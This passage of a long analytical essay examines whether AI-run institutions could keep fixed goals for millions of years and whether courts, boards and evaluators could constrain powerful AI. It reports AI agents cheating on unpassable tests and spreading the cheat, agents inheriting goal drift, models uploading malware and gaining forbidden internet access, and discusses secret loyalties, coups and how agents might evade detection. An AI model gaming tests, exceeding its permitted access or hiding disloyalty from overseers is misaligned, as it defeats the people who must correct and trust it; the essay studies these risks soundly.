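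They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because one that accepted complete stagnation would rarely meet anything new. To last trillions of years, it would also have to reach other stars before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. Because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift, they are least confident about keeping the AI systems loyal.

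### Four reasons why states have been unstable

History is the obvious evidence against the proposal. In response, Finnveden and colleagues list four past sources of instability and explain why they expect each to weaken.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it, as in Japan, which had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth. Nobody has created one, but it has been technically feasible for only a short time, so its absence is weak evidence about whether anyone will.

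Ageing and death bring new leaders and new generations of voters, whose views may differ from their predecessors'. The size of this effect is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. AI systems would not age, and an assassin could not kill one that existed in many copies.

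New technologies can favour new values. Farming favoured hierarchy over equality, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would be safe even before then, because no invention would give a small faction enough of an advantage to overtake it. This is their least convincing answer, because a better kind of AI might give a faction that advantage. They accept that the institution might have to ban any AI superior to its own.

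Rebellions usually succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside. Aligned AI guards would do neither, and the rest of the population would be too weak to win without their help. A board with an aligned AI workforce would not have faced the staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

### How the institution would keep its goal

The first step in the proposal is to store the institution's goal in a mind instead of a text, because a text can't answer questions about cases its writers never considered. The judge in the Buck case, for example, had only a will to interpret. The mind could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a software copy of a particular person's brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time asking the founders about borderline cases. Either could hold a complicated goal, such as keeping government democratic or always doing what a certain group would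 have wanted.

Digital error correction would then protect the stored mind from hardware faults. The simplest method is to store several copies of every bit and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at the next check, three copies give a wrong majority 0.03% of the time and five copies 0.001%. More efficient codes can make errors as rare as needed with modest extra storage. Long calculations also need protection, because errors can build up from one step to the next. The institution would run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. A calculation of w steps then takes roughly w × log(w) steps, which is manageable even when w is enormous.

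Error correction solves a real problem, but that problem didn't end any of the earlier institutions. The wording of the Ming law code never changed, while officials added precedents around it. Goal drift usually came from how people applied the rules, which error correction doesn't address.

The institution would keep copies of everything in many places and replace any that it lost, so it would survive a local disaster such as a meteor hitting one of its computers. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy it. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risk that natural disasters will end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of getting through a million years. AI systems should do better, because they don't catch diseases or need crops. With nuclear power or stored energy,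 they could wait out the dark years after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

The next mechanism addresses the risk that what an AI system has to learn in order to act competently might also change its values. When a new kind of case came up, the institution would restart the original version, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a judgment. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, it could brief several copies in different ways and let them compare their conclusions. Answers that depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments would be a sign of drift. If nobody could find the cause, the institution could pick a safe second-best option and keep its AI systems away from the question in future.

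Everyday work would still need systems with more experience. The institution would reset them to a tested state as often as the work allowed, and less experienced copies would supervise them. For example, a research system might spend months on a problem, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. Testers would also simulate crises to check the systems' loyalty.

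A disloyal system could pass all of these tests if it misbehaved only in situations that the testers couldn't simulate, such as ones that unfold over many years. Finnveden and colleagues hope that testers could catch such a system by reading its internal computations. Current methods fall well short of this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a 2023 breakthrough that let researchers match combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. Different teams then got different maps of the same model, and the field gave up hope that one technique would explain everything.

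Finally, the institution could remove random drift by asking many systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge a question independently, and following the majority.

### Votes among copies

Suppose that 11 copies vote and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least six are wrong is

P = Σ C(11,k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(11−k) (for k from 6 to 11)

which is about 0.03%. Now add a 1% chance of an error that affects every copy, perhaps because the original has a flaw or all the briefings leave out the same fact. The chance of a wrong majority rises to

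0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0003 ≈ 1%

| Voters | Wrong majority with independent errors only | With a 1% shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 27 | 0.000006% | 1.00% |

If the institution made one critical decision a year, 27 voters with independent errors would be reliable enough for a million years. With the shared error, it would make a critical mistake about once a century, no matter how many copies it added.

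Today's models share many errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions were correct. When they ran one model several times, it made nearly the same mistakes each time, with a median correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three runs gained almost nothing. The errors of openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6.

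If voters are right with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large committee in Li and Hai's model is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, this is 4.9%, so even infinitely many voters would only halve the error rate of one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

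The copies in the proposal would have different experiences and briefings, so their errors should be less alike than those of repeated runs, though all the copies would still descend from one original.

Errors can also spread between systems that see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to cheat on the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

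Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results count against any plan in which copies confer before they vote, since a mistake, once accepted, could spread to almost all of them. But the spread is not inevitable, because one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. The evidence is also limited, as Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. A group of different models would contain some agents that resist. In an institution made of copies of one model, either all or none of the agents might resist, and its founders would need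 to know which.

The experiments also provide some support for resets. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Warnings also helped, mainly when they came before the system had accepted the cheat.

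### A constitution enforced by AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill applies these mechanisms to government in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would build an AGI that understood a constitution and had the goal of enforcing it. The AGI could run the country itself, or every military and police AI could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that the working systems had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

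A constitution enforced by AI systems would not have to be self-enforcing in Weingast's sense, because it would no longer depend on citizens and officials acting together. The party that replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges would have had much more trouble replacing an AI judge that had many copies and commanded the police.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, even if neither dominated the world. Each would have to verify that all military and police AI on both sides would obey the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if inspectors learned to read an AI's goals from its internal structure. Both countries might want such a treaty to avoid war and economic conflict.

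The founders would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to hold power for only ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to 1.3 million years. If the government has a 99% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all is 84%. With a 95% chance for each period, that falls to 42%. The plan works only if the government's yearly risk of losing power halves from each period to the next, and no study has found that past states became safer as they aged.

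### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal.

Experiments partly support the worry that AI systems' goals will change with experience. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise the profits of a fictional fund while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, but several drifted when they took over from an older model that had already done so. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model trained on data it had generated became less safe, and increasingly so as training continued.

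Finnveden and colleagues reply that frequent resets would give a system little time to drift, and that designers could avoid many of the things that change people, such as hunger and social pressure. This is reasonable, but a freshly restarted system still has to read what its predecessors did, and the results of Menon and colleagues show that it can pick up their drift from the record. An institution can't last a million years without records, so it would need some way to tell which ones to trust.

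Another objection is that the concepts in a goal may lose their meaning. Suppose an AGI has to preserve democracy and people learn to copy their own minds. If every copy gets a vote, a rich person can create a million voters, but if copies get no vote, most of the population may have no say. A restarted original could give an answer, but the founders may never have had a view for it to recall.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, a cautious institution could avoid such questions, in this case by banning the copying of minds. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology. That would probably work for a long time, but it would make the institution extremely rigid, and an institution that stopped technology too early could never leave Earth. They also concede that institutions that keep reflecting on their values might all end up with similar values. In that case, only institutions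 that refused to reflect could preserve whatever goal their founders chose.

Competition could also continue. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, considers it the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes three ways it might end anyway. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. If competition continues, he expects the most productive and aggressive beings to spread, whatever anyone's founding values were.

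Ending competition might also make it harder to replace an institution that decays. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that large systems tend to decay from within. Programmers keep patching old software until every change affects something else, and eventually they replace it. Legal codes become tangled similarly. A company with outdated software can lose to a rival, but a world institution would have no rival. Restarting the original judge would not simplify millions of years of accumulated procedures, though AI staff might be much better than people at doing so.

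The most serious objection is that alignment may fail. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a permanent institution would only have to solve an easier version of the alignment problem. Its AI systems would not need to be more capable than people, and their values would only have to be close to the founders'. The systems could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competitors that took less care.

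Developers have not yet solved even this version of the problem. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) quotes Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's in-house think tank as saying Claude, the company's AI model, does not follow its written constitution 100% of the time. In one case, a Claude model called Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. The company then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

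More time may solve the problem, but the argument gives no reason to expect a solution before AGI arrives. Without one, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. A failure of alignment could therefore still lock in an order that no human had chosen.

### Whether permanence would be desirable

The best argument for a permanent institution is that it could prevent disasters that must not happen even once, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation. It could also protect basic rights from later rulers, including those who wanted to lock in something worse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing it so that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change it. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect such reflection could easily cause lock-in itself.

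The main argument against permanence is that founders make mistakes. Norway's constitution, for example, kept Jews out of the country until 1851. A faithful copy of a founder would preserve the founder's errors, so the ghost of Madison, who owned slaves, would be a poor guide on slavery. Jefferson objected to binding the next generation, and here the rules could bind every later one. In February 2026 MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet.

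Permanent institutions run by AI would also help tyrants, who would no longer depend on people willing to obey them. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had filled the army, the police and the Politburo with digital copies of himself. Future rulers might not even need force if they could design a population that approved of them.

The AI systems could suffer. Finnveden and colleagues accept that constantly resetting and testing human minds would be seriously wrong, and that doing the same to AI minds might be wrong too. One test they describe would run thousands of copies of a person through stressful conversations or years of simulated life. It may be possible to design minds that this treatment doesn't harm, but nobody knows how to check. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it is "deeply uncertain" about the model's moral status,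 while Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare in the code for its models. A permanent institution might run far more AI minds than there are people, so the harm from a mistake about their welfare could outweigh everything the institution did for human rights.

Permanence is therefore easier to defend for a few narrow rules than for a whole set of values. A ban on civilisation-ending weapons leaves later generations free to change almost everything else, and a mistake in it would probably do less harm than having no ban. Even the rule that people may always vote for change restricts later generations, because somebody has to decide in advance who counts as a voter and what counts as a free vote. Those decisions would be as hard to undo as the rest of the design.

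## Whether human institutions could constrain a powerful AI for long

An AI-run institution needs AI systems that stay loyal to its purpose, and developers can't yet guarantee that. The alternative is for people to go on limiting AI through courts, regulators, company boards and elections. Those institutions grew up to limit human rulers, and where they succeeded, they relied on five facts:

- Rulers needed other people to cooperate with them.
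- They died.
- The people who oversaw them could understand what they were doing.
- Others could see when they broke the rules.
- No ruler was far stronger than everyone else combined.

None of these need hold for an AI system far more capable than its overseers, though people could preserve some of them by design.

### Which conditions design could preserve

Cooperation probably mattered most. A ruler whose soldiers refuse orders has no power, and OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out once the staff sided with him. Today's AI systems also depend on people, who make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. But AGI could by definition do every task at least as cheaply as a human, so it would no longer need to depend on people once machines could also do the physical work. Governments could preserve this dependence by requiring human operators at critical points. That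 would cost money, and any country or company that dropped the requirement would gain an advantage, so it would probably last only under an agreement that bound all serious competitors.

Death is easier to imitate, because developers already replace their models often and a law could set a maximum term. The Venetians used each doge's death to revise his successor's oath, and a scheduled replacement would give overseers the same opportunity. Replacement would help much less if the old system took part in building the new one, because AI agents can inherit drift from their predecessors. People would therefore need to control each successor's training.

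Human institutions would find it very hard to keep understanding a powerful AI well enough to judge its conduct. The Venetians who investigated dead doges judged conduct of a kind they knew from their own lives. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve, but they leave open who would enforce them. They prefer to measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

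Some work is much easier to check than to do. A computer can verify every step of a proof that no person could have found, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a thirty-year economic plan serves the people it affects. Overseers could therefore still be able to check an AI's work in some fields long after they had lost that ability in others.

Design could improve visibility more than any of the other conditions. A company can record everything an AI system does on the company's own computers, test copies of it and read its written reasoning, while no one could do any of this with a king. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals. The records are also private, so they can't give citizens the shared knowledge they need in Weingast's game, where everyone must know that a violation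 has occurred.

A new rule cannot restore a balance of power that has already been lost. Venetian merchants could restrain a doge because together they were stronger than he was. If one AI system, or the group that commanded it, became stronger than every possible coalition, its opponents could not enforce any rule against it. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, therefore want governments to prepare in advance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

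Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate the risk of losing control as low only if countries build an Off Switch and eventually use it. They rate it as medium if rival states hold back one another's projects by threatening sabotage, and high under either an American national project or light regulation. These ratings are judgments, and they accept that an Off Switch would be difficult to implement. Even with an Off Switch, they see a medium risk of harmful lock-in. A body that could halt AI development everywhere would be very powerful, and emergency bodies can become permanent, as Venice's Council of Ten did.

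### AI systems that obey the law

The hopeful view is that AI could strengthen institutions, because people can design the AI systems that work in them. Law restrains people partly by threatening to punish them, which is unlikely to work on software that can't go to prison. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should instead build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. Otherwise, people could use what they call "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owner and willing to break the law. The law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights.

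Law-following AI agents would have advantages over human officials. It is hard to know whether a general will refuse an illegal order until somebody gives one, but testers could give an AI agent thousands of simulated orders before it started work. These agents could also help with oversight by checking far more records than human auditors could read.

But an agent that follows the law also follows bad laws. In El Salvador, it would presumably have accepted the new constitutional judges' ruling that President Bukele could run again. Laws also conflict and leave gaps, so somebody would have to decide which interpretation the agents should use. And the proposal depends on alignment, because a system that only appeared to respect the law might pass the same tests as one that did.

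Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence in *Institutional AI*. They expect capable models to develop goals of their own and to treat written safety rules as optional when the rules get in the way. They would therefore place AI agents in a system of roles, monitoring, rewards and sanctions. A "governance graph" would specify who may act, what overseers can observe, what consequences each action has, and how to record and review evidence. The aim is to make the rules self-enforcing, so that obeying them is an agent's best choice whatever its goals.

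A simple condition shows where this could fail. If an agent gains G by breaking a rule and loses L when overseers catch it, which happens with probability p, obedience pays only if

p × L > G

If an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 50 when caught, overseers must catch more than one violation in five to deter it. A more capable agent may be better at avoiding detection, which lowers p, the chance of being caught, and harder to replace or switch off, which lowers L, the loss when caught. Incentives should therefore work best on agents about as capable as their overseers, and worst on the more capable systems that cause the most concern.

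AI overseers could raise p again, but Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models can share the biases of the models they watch and that several supervisors can fail together. They recommend using different kinds of evidence, observing the agents in more than one way, and giving each overseer separate authority. Benedictine visitations also kept overseers separate by using monks from other abbeys as inspectors.

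Some experimental evidence supports relying on rules instead of on the character of the agents. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated settlement whose inhabitants have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A central ledger checks each attempted act against the true state of the simulation and rejects invalid ones. The researchers reset the inhabitants in the middle of tasks, gave them false information and replaced them all with a language model. The inhabitants' behaviour changed a great deal, but the ledger never accepted the same work twice or recorded unfinished work as complete. It also rejected all 5,455 invalid attempts that inhabitants made because of false information.

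Marsden and colleagues ran each of these conditions only three times, and no real court has perfect knowledge of the facts. They also acknowledge that they did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the rules, which is the case that matters most here.

### Loyal AI in the hands of a few

A powerful AI could destroy the limits on power even while under human control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use obedient AI to take over a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Insiders at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before governments and armies began to use them. A few people could also have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy or cyberattacks.

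This danger could arrive earlier than a system beyond human understanding, because the AI would only have to be good enough to replace the people who might refuse. Suppose that an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, and that each has an independent 10% chance of stopping it. The chance that nobody does is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If AI systems that always obey the leader replace 15 of these officials, the probability rises to 59%. If copies of one model hold all 20 posts, they will probably all make the same choice. They would be a better safeguard than 20 people if the model reliably put the law above the leader, but no safeguard if it were loyal to the leader.

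Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the company that built them. They also want independent checks for secret loyalties, and several parties to share access to the most powerful systems.

For now, anyone plotting to seize power with AI would face serious obstacles. Armies still consist mostly of people, rivals might have similar AI, and insiders would have to deceive the colleagues who train and test the models. These obstacles will shrink as AI takes over more military and research work. If a government waited until AI ran its army before setting new limits, it would have to ask the person who controlled that army to accept them. Many leaders have evaded limits on their power, including Augustus and the presidents who got around term limits.

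### Institutions that no longer need people

Law-following AI would help much less against a change that breaks no laws. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any coup or rebellion by AI. States look after citizens partly because they need taxes, workers and soldiers. Companies similarly need employees and customers. When AI can do a job better and more cheaply, institutions benefit from using it and risk falling behind if they refuse. Each replacement can be sensible, but together they weaken institutions' reasons to serve people.

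Elections would continue but might not make up for this loss. Businesses that grew rich from AI could influence laws and public opinion, while people who no longer earned much would have fewer means to resist. The Ming emperors who left their paperwork to eunuchs are a small historical parallel, since they kept their formal authority while others made the decisions.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests how a government could lose the ability to recover. Officials keep moving money and experts from long-term problems to visible crises, and rely on AI to fill the gap. Eventually too few people have the skill to challenge its recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can contest decisions and long-term problems get a guaranteed share of attention. These figures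 follow from equations Sahoo chose and are not a forecast. Sahoo's remedies include protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions, even when this is slower.

The main doubt about gradual disempowerment is whether people would lose their rights when institutions stopped needing their work. Retired people in rich democracies keep their vote and receive generous benefits, although few of them work. Norway has remained a democracy despite earning enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, even though oil wealth reduces a government's need for taxes. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people can protect their rights if they act early enough. But Norway still depends on human workers, soldiers and officials, and pensioners have children who expect to grow old themselves, so neither case shows what would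 happen if a state needed almost nobody.

### Experiments on organising AI agents

Researchers can't yet test a state run by AGI, but they can test how organisation changes the behaviour of today's AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents built on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

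One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even without any false alarms. The agents could not meet both requirements and had to choose between safety and cost.

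Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and at most about five for two less capable models. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave.

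In the sepsis task, single agents did 24 points better than teams, averaged over the models. The gap was mostly due to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often and tried less often to fix the harm they found. The gap fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

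Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. Ethics leads also helped teams that wrote consulting proposals. These results fit the historical cases in which somebody had both the duty and the power to enforce a rule. But these agents were trying to cooperate, and the safety lead ran on the same model as the rest, so the remedy might not work against disloyal agents. All five models came from Anthropic, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also classified the agents' behaviour.

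Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical political institutions into arrangements of AI agents and ran each on three language models. In the Tang China version, for example, one agent drafts a plan, another can send it back for revision, and six "ministries" carry it out. The table shows average scores on 23 short office tasks, such as managing calendars and drafting emails.

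| Arrangement | How it works | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No division of work | 31% | 22% | 64% |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of command | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Soviet party-state | Chain of command | 62% | 9% | 63% |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of command | 59% | 67% | 46% |
| Tang China | One review stage | 88% | 22% | 27% |
| United States | Five review stages | 43% | 13% | 51% |
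| Edo Japan | Units working in parallel | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Athens | Seven voters | 68% | 13% | 58% |

No arrangement was best for every model. The Tang design had the highest score on MiniMax, but on Kimi the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps. The American design did poorly partly because a rejection at any stage ended the task. On 104 harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from nearly 60 points to 8–12 points.

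Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, and with only 23 tasks, chance could easily move a score by ten points. The arrangements also differed in the number of agents and their instructions, not just in the flow of decisions. More importantly, the scores measure how well agents finish office work. The American constitution was designed to make some actions difficult, so a low score is weak evidence of how well its checks would restrain a powerful agent.

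### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's two pauses

AI companies have begun to set up oversight of their most capable systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said the company's own risk report had understated the acceleration. That criticism is good evidence of METR's independence,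 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Altman had also promised evaluators employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire gave narrower access. Apollo's team of six has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

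In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

These evaluators make violations more visible and help outsiders understand the systems, but they depend on access that the companies chose to give. OpenAI says its programme also fulfils commitments under a White House accord. In the successful communities that Cox and colleagues reviewed, monitors usually answered to the users. Bank examiners answer to the state, which can penalise a bank that refuses them access.

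OpenAI's pauses in 2026 tested whether a company would stop when its safeguards failed. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also cited early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model as a reason for stronger safeguards. Under the company's new rules, monitoring tools had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

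On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring model detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October without a live internet connection.

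Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The models also stop if the halt system itself fails. Every research job that uses AI agents also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

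OpenAI detected a violation, stopped valuable work and changed its rules within weeks, which is much better than many institutions in earlier sections managed. But the second incident came only about a month after it announced new safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided when training could resume. A state can impose limits from outside, and California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

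A laboratory that pauses also loses ground if its competitors continue. OpenAI says it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and it argues for common standards. Its position resembles that of a citizen in Weingast's game, who has to decide whether to resist without knowing who else will.

### Drawing conclusions about centuries

Even a perfect record over a few months would reveal little about long-term risk. If a safeguard has worked for T years without failing, the highest constant hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is

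λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Three months without a failure are therefore compatible with as many as 12 failures a year. To rule out a yearly risk of failure above 1%, overseers would need 300 years without a failure. For the founder's target of about 0.01%, they would need roughly 28,500 years. A hundred companies could accumulate 300 years of experience in three years, but this would only count if their safeguards failed independently, which is unlikely when the companies use similar methods.

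The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, but AI systems are becoming more capable. Suppose that oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing in its first year. If that hazard never changed, the median time to failure would be almost 700 years. If it doubled every year because AI improved faster than its overseers, the median would be less than ten years. To last for centuries, oversight would have to improve at least as fast as AI does, or people would have to stop making AI more capable.

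Short experiments are better at exposing weak designs than at proving that strong ones will last. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, gave good reason not to rely on mutual review among copies of one model. A harder test would ask a capable agent in a secure environment to find ways around an institution's rules, and measure how often less capable overseers noticed. There would be strong reason not to use a design that failed this test, while a pass would support using it for systems of about that ability. Overseers would need to repeat the test before relying on the design for anything more capable.
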